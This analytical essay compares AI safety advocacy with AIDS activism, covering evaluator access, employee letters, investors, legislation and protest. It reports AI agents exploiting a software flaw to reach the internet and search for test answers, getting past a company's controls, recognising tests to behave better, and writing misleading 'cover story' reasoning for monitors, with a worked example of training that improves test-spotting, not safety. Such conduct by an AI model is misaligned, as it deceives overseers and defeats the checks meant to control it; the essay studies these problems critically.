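Some of these critics have their own quarrels with OpenAI. The company had fired Korbak, and the parent company of Mother Jones has sued it. But they are plainly right that OpenAI did not keep the promise, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking permission. Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, agreed but was still glad to see credible assessors doing useful work. His view seems fair, especially given the limits on an earlier pilot review that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in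 pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research could publish only a broad summary of that review and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, although OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards.

Apollo's rule on employee statements will probably matter more than the missing Slack account. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings, so the public would learn that something was missing, but not what. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it only delays the news when a finding is merely embarrassing.

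How to fund evaluators is also unsettled. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is better placed to refuse company money. But companies still choose their evaluators, and they may pass over one with a reputation for harshness.

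### Access without a vote

AIDS activists could vote on the ACTG's committees but did not always have the facts, as Harrington found with saquinavir. AI evaluators have nearly the opposite problem. METR's staff at Anthropic can examine internal records in detail but cannot vote on whether the company trains or releases a model.

A single vote on a large committee seldom decides anything, so the evaluators may well have the better arrangement, but their position is less secure. The ACTG spent public money and its officials answered to Congress, so expelling people with AIDS from its committees would have been very awkward. An AI company can let a four-month agreement lapse. Until then, the evaluator's main power is to publish, so the rules on redaction matter more to it than having a desk at the company.

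On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* contrasted OpenAI's terms with the powers of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should force companies to submit to outside investigation after a serious enough incident. The monitoring board that cut short the 1986 AZT trial is another possible model. None of the published agreements gives an AI evaluator both the access and the power that the board had.

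### Whom the advocates represent

A person with HIV could learn from a blood test that he belonged to the group whose lives depended on the research. An AI system that escapes human control would endanger everyone, including the people who built it. That makes the cause important, but it also makes it hard for anyone to claim to speak for those affected, because humanity as a whole can't hold a meeting or elect a delegate. An executive who expects AI to cure diseases is also part of the group, and has as good a claim to speak for it as PauseAI does.

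Campaigners need a constituency more than evaluators do, because evaluators can gain standing from their knowledge alone. AIDS activists could tell researchers what patients would tolerate, but an advocate for humanity has no comparable inside knowledge.

Polls are the closest thing AI safety advocates have to a mandate. In a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72 percent of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023, according to Transformer. In a 2026 NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI more negatively on balance than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 Seismic poll, every demographic group ranked the risk to human existence last among its concerns about AI, Transformer reports. People seem to want more control over AI companies, but mostly for reasons other than existential risk,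 the advocates' main concern.

Some advocates therefore want to organise around harms people already suffer. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First follows the community organiser's rule of starting with the people most affected, because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest". The people most affected include graduates who cannot find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Few of them belong to the AI safety movement. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, although the Seismic poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

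Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, similarly argues that the dangers of AI feel abstract to most people and that movements need stories about particular victims. One of its examples is Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The article credits activists who rallied around his arrest with San Francisco's ban on the technology, but the city passed its ban in May 2019, before his arrest in January 2020. The Hollywood writers and actors who went on strike in 2023 are a better example. They were a clearly defined group, they knew which uses of AI they wanted the studios to restrict, and the studios could not make films without them.

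AI policy researcher and writer Anton Leicht argued against a broad popular movement in September 2025. He thought AI safety's two main political assets were the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He expected such a movement to be "captured by reductive overtones" and to press for bad policies. The demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, may do little about the gravest risks, and the law that finally passes could leave those risks out. He also worried that association with "perceived crackpot protesters" would harm serious organisations.

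An attack in April 2026 gave that last worry some support. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer drew the opposite lesson, arguing that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. One attack is too little evidence to decide between the two views.

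McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and will listen to whichever groups turn up. The Seismic poll supports McCoy, since advocates for a concern that already ranks last have little to lose by joining a coalition. But a coalition is harder to hold together in AI than it was in AIDS. The women and prisoners whose needs ACT UP members raised had the same virus as other patients, so a drug that worked would have helped them all. In AI, a law against fake sexual images would help the victims of those images but wouldn't make a powerful AI system any easier to control.

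Some demands would serve both groups. Requiring companies to report serious incidents and open their records to outsiders would help both a man misidentified by a machine and an evaluator looking for signs of deception. PauseAI US already works roughly this way, accepting anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons. Leicht's objection is strongest against a coalition whose members share only a dislike of AI companies, but much weaker against one that agrees on a particular measure. Even then, a content moderator who joins to improve her working conditions has not asked anyone to speak for her about superhuman AI.

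### Telling expertise from confident error

Outsiders can be fluent and well qualified but still wrong, like the scientist who denied that HIV causes AIDS. In AIDS research, such mistakes eventually became clear because anyone could count how many patients lived and died. AI safety advocates are warning of a disaster that has not happened, and the worst outcome they fear would leave no one alive to check their prediction.

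Acceptance by AI developers is a weak test of an outsider's credibility. Douglas Richman's respect for Harrington was meaningful because Richman had at first thought Harrington's lecture worthless. Many people at the AI companies started from the same ideas as the safety advocates, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced a wide public to the fear of uncontrollable AI and helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to one in which people alarmed by climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

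Smaller predictions are more useful because events can test them. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models could be dangerous before their public release. The agents in the July 2026 test included an internal OpenAI model, and the attack took place during development, which fits METR's argument. This supports the advocates' view that outsiders need to examine models before release. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would kill everyone, since these agents seem to have been trying to pass a test.

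The attack also surprised some of the experts. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot. Her surprise counts against her earlier forecasts but modestly in favour of her method, because she could not have been surprised if her theory fitted every possible event. Other claims don't depend on forecasts. When METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, the company's engineers could check whether the weaknesses were real.

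A prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is harder to test. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that he expects every human being to die if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Nobody has built such a system, so nothing that has happened counts directly against it. He may be right, but it is reasonable to ask him what he expects to see beforehand that a sceptic would not.

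Officials can also require stronger evidence for larger requests. They do not need to settle how likely extinction is before letting an evaluator read transcripts. The company gives up some staff time and runs some risk that its secrets will reach a rival. Slowing the development of AI would sacrifice far more, including whatever good the delayed systems would have done, so the people who call for it need a stronger case. They can reply that conclusive evidence may arrive only with the disaster. This argument is serious when the harm cannot be undone, but a confident outsider who is wrong can make it just as easily. It is strongest for measures that would produce evidence, such as giving evaluators earlier access to models in training.

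## Bargaining power and demands in AI safety advocacy

AIDS researchers dealt with activists partly because trials needed volunteers who would stay in them. AI developers don't need volunteers to train a model, but they do need staff, customers and investors, and they need governments to leave them free to work. Transformer argued that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over the companies than researchers who write papers about safety do. Most AI safety advocates therefore have bargaining power only if they can persuade these groups to use their leverage.

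### Employees

Skilled employees are the closest equivalent to trial volunteers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI researchers had bargaining power because they were in short supply and hard to replace. In April 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military AI contract. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they had left.

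Google could give up one contract and carry on with the rest of its business. Employees who want their company to build AI more slowly are asking it to give up much more. Quitting may not help either, because the company can hire someone less worried. By contrast, an AIDS trial that loses a volunteer has one fewer patient, whatever the next volunteer believes.

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they were asking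 only for the means to slow down later, although Gold (2026) reported the letter for CNN as a call to slow down, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

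The signatories did not threaten to stop working, and they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter puts little pressure on leaders who signed it themselves. It is better evidence that many people who work on the technology are worried about it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, valued the letter for making that worry common knowledge. Employees who know that their colleagues share it may find it easier to refuse something later.

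By November some employees wanted to go further. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that many employees doubted the companies could safely release their strongest models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. People who talk to reporters are probably more alarmed than their colleagues, so their accounts do not show how common these views were.

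Some employees at Anthropic asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on. Amodei rejected this and urged them to stop listening to outside activists, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On 30 November, twelve days after that article, he announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company had planned to start in November, so it had probably decided on the delay before the article appeared. Pressure from staff may have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell.

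Job applicants may influence companies more quietly. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this story, since it justifies Anthropic's strategy of competing to set an example. Mowshowitz added in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that recruits may name a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

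Employees' bargaining power may not last. Belfield expected universities to train more AI researchers, which would make each one easier to replace. If companies succeed in automating AI research, they will also need fewer people for the work that worried the signatories of the July letter. AIDS researchers could never replace patients, but AI employees may become easier to replace, so those who intend to refuse have a reason to do so early.

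### Customers, investors and insurers

The campaigner John Sherman wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business". Belfield thought companies selling to the public were more sensitive to opinion than companies with a few large clients. But losing its heaviest individual users may not hurt an AI developer much. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, a $200-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude allowed use worth more than $11,000 at the company's ordinary prices. Those prices are well above cost, and few people use their whole allowance, so the figures do not prove that Anthropic loses money on its subscribers. Losing large business customers would hurt more, but they would need a reason to leave together.

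Customers also have no direct say over models that a company never sells. Mills reports a debate about whether to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping models internal would not make them safe. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, which a boycott of OpenAI's products would have affected only by reducing the company's income.

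Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.3 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that the prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. Investors bought the shares anyway. In early trading five days later, on the day Mills's article appeared, the price fell below the offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors care about safety, because a share price can fall for many reasons. An investor who thinks a company might end the world also gains little by selling, since the danger remains whoever owns the shares.

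Insurers can charge more for a risk or refuse to cover it. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Exclusions like these make AI more expensive for the firms that use it, which gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. They do less to prevent a catastrophe on the scale that safety advocates fear, because no insurer could pay for one. Insurers' influence also depends on courts holding companies responsible. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm even when they have followed new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

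### Voters and audit laws

AIDS activists wanted the FDA to use a power it already had differently. No American agency has comparable power over AI models, so safety advocates have to persuade legislators to create it before they can argue about how to use it.

By early December 2026, politicians had made many proposals for regulating AI. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to limit AI systems' work on building more powerful successors and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would start work on its recommendations with the legislature in January. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum for AI safety rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Leading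 the Future, a pro-industry network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, had raised more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

Voters may also act too late. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued as it was. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Hashim and colleagues thought states could probably act faster than Congress and that it was too early to give up on legislation. Christiano's estimate is one person's judgement, but if he is roughly right, an election two years away gives advocates little bargaining power now.

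Measures that require outside audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, demand less of companies than a ban does. A legal requirement would still help with the main weakness of the evaluators' voluntary agreements, which is that a company can end an audit by letting the contract lapse. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays still has a reason to be lenient, and one who checks only whether the company followed its own safety plan cannot say whether the plan was good enough. Auditors also need a regulator that can act on their findings, as the FDA could by refusing to approve a drug after a bad trial.

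### What companies and governments already want

Drug companies and deregulators wanted the faster approval that AIDS activists demanded, for their own reasons. Some of what AI safety advocates want also suits AI developers. Models that follow instructions are easier to sell, so developers have commercial reasons to fund some safety research. InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, and that more than 100 others would follow. Giving outside evaluators access can also help a company, since a good report from a respected evaluator may reassure customers and legislators.

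Even these more modest demands only partly match companies' interests. Companies are less likely to fund research that might show they should not build their next model, and they have little reason to want an evaluator who would say so in public.

Slower development is much harder to reconcile with those interests. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If only one slows down, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the world is hardly safer. So both keep going, though each may sincerely want a rule that binds both. *Pacing the Frontier* described this problem, stating that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. A drug company, by contrast, gained from early approval whether or not its rivals got it too.

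*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would apply to every leading developer. The table compares what Anthropic itself was doing with Amodei's proposals, as described by InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

| Proposed rule | Anthropic's own practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies assess risks before training a model or using it internally | It has begun such assessments |
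| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block unsafe ones | Outsiders test its models but cannot block them |
| Evaluators get access like that of employees | It has given METR this kind of access |
| A new model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successors | It plans to try a wait of 14 days |
| Companies must meet safety thresholds before making models more capable | It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

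The 14-day wait shows how much competition limits what one company will do. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic plans to try on its own. This fits his argument that companies need a common rule, but it also means Anthropic has so far accepted only a small part of the burden.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) distrusted the proposal's source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed with Amodei's first essay on the subject that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A rule that slows everyone down may well help the leading company stay ahead. That doesn't make it a bad rule, since deregulators also had selfish reasons for supporting AIDS activists. But powerful allies also shape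 the details, as drug companies did when they got accelerated approval extended to less deadly diseases. A safety bill Anthropic proposed would do nothing for most of the people AI has already harmed, because according to Tom's Hardware it would apply only to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it halted much of its work with its strongest models after an agent got past its controls. The second pause cannot have held the company back for long, because it had released another leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). These pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop to fix a particular fault, but weaker evidence that it would accept a slower pace when nothing had visibly gone wrong. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers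 has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem.

Amodei himself rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits. President Trump goes further. According to InfoCom, he has played down the wider worries about AI, warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and argued for lighter regulation by citing the danger of China catching up. His administration brought the leading companies together, but they promised only to police themselves.

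AIDS activists shared a goal with deregulators, who also wanted fewer FDA restrictions, but AI safety advocates want the government to impose more restrictions. Amodei has tried to find other common ground by combining the rules he proposes with tighter limits on selling chips to China, which he says would give American companies room to be careful. This may appeal to officials who care mainly about staying ahead of China. But officials can adopt the export controls without the rules, since restricting Chinese companies doesn't require slowing American ones.

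### Whether a good test result means a safe model

AI safety advocates cannot measure their success by counting deaths, since the absence of a disaster would not show that they had prevented one. They have to rely on other measures, above all how models behave in safety evaluations. These tests resemble surrogate markers, since people use them in place of an outcome they cannot wait for. They raise the same question of whether a change that improves the test result also improves what happens in use.

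There are reasons to doubt what tests and monitoring show about AI models. In 2025 several developers and outside testers reported that models sometimes recognised when they were being tested, and tended to behave better when they did. In 2026 Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Her sources were anonymous and the companies have not published the evidence, but the sources' account fits the earlier findings.

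Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2 percent of all other tasks. In 1,000 tests, it will misbehave about four times. If developers then train it further, the training might make the model safer, or only better at recognising tests.

| | Tests the model recognises | Expected failures in 1,000 tests | Expected failures in 1,000 real tasks |
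|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| Training makes it safer | 80% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Training makes it better at spotting tests | 99% | 0.2 | 20 |

The test results improve twentyfold in both cases, but only one of the models is safer. The useless drug that raised CD4 counts as much as the good one did posed the same problem. To tell the two models apart, developers have to watch them in real use or write tests that the models cannot recognise as tests.

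Safety evaluations are worse than CD4 counts in one respect, because a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, while a drug cannot. Mills explains that training can also reward cheating, since developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by forbidden means. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and searched for the answers to their test, according to OpenAI's account as reported by The Decoder.

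In other respects, evaluators have an easier task than doctors did. They can run the same test thousands of times, change one detail and run it again, and study a model's inner workings. They can also learn which tests predict ordinary failures, such as bad advice or deleted files, by comparing test results with what happens after release. They cannot learn which tests predict a model's escape from human control in this way, because they would need multiple escapes to compare with the test results.

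A bad result is also more informative than a good one. If a model attacks a company during a test, it has shown that it can and sometimes will. If it passes 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, even if it never realised it was being tested. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks would fail about 3,000 times, and it might do that many in a day. Good results would therefore support sceptics of the danger less than bad results would support those who warn of it, but both groups should want tests that resemble real use.

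Similar doubts apply to measures of how fast AI is advancing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, and suggested that the measure could help the industry pace development. Regulators could then limit this number, but a model that predicts text better is not necessarily more dangerous, and many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which developers use after the first stage. A limit would encourage them to rely even more on later training.

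### Protest and negotiation

In the AIDS movement, the same person often negotiated and protested in the same week. Sociologists call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it helps the moderates. A radical flank may make the moderates' demands look reasonable and force officials to talk to somebody, or it may make officials and the public distrust the whole movement.

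Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that disruptive protest can help or harm a cause, and that violence is especially likely to do harm. Her example of protest that helped was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Most of the public disliked them, but Social Change Lab says the protests drew so much attention to insulation that more moderate groups won policy changes. Insulate Britain judged that its campaign had failed to meet its goals. Many people also wanted warmer homes and lower bills, so it is hard to know how much the protests contributed.

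In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligent AI. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Late that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's house, and police reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in the suspect's bag.

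So far it is hard to see either effect in what the companies did. The violence did not stop moderates from making progress. Within six months of the attack on Altman's house, more than 1,000 employees had signed the July letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised evaluators better access. The protests probably did not cause this progress, because the largest involved a couple of hundred people at most and the July letter followed directly on the Hugging Face attack. The commentator Andrew Curran thought that attitudes among people he knew at the companies had begun to change in June, when they saw what new models could do in internal tests. That is one man's impression, but it fits the order of events better than the idea that protest changed their minds.

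Activists may have influenced employees more than executives. Amodei would have had little reason to tell his staff to stop listening to outside activists if none of them had been listening. His remark also shows how easily an executive can use confrontation as a reason to dismiss a demand, by treating the demand as coming from outside the company. The protesters in San Francisco in March 2026 had made a fairly moderate demand, that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did too. A company could accept that without losing ground to a rival. Four months later, more than 1,000 employees asked the government to prepare for similar coordination.

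Moderates can also become too dependent on the companies to criticise them. In November 2026 an unlikely group of critics signed a statement saying that Anthropic was not a safe company and used its reputation for safety to gain power. Dan Hendrycks, one of the signatories, said that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. He did not name the groups, so nobody can check this, and some may have agreed out of politeness. But his claim is believable, because METR's investigators had admitted to a similar worry about losing access.

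Moderates in AI safety also have less to offer in a negotiation than AIDS activists did. Negotiators such as David Barr could use the threat of angrier protesters because they belonged to the same movement. A METR researcher has no such connection to people on hunger strike outside a lab. METR could not call off a PauseAI protest, and it would risk its reputation for independence if a company thought it could.
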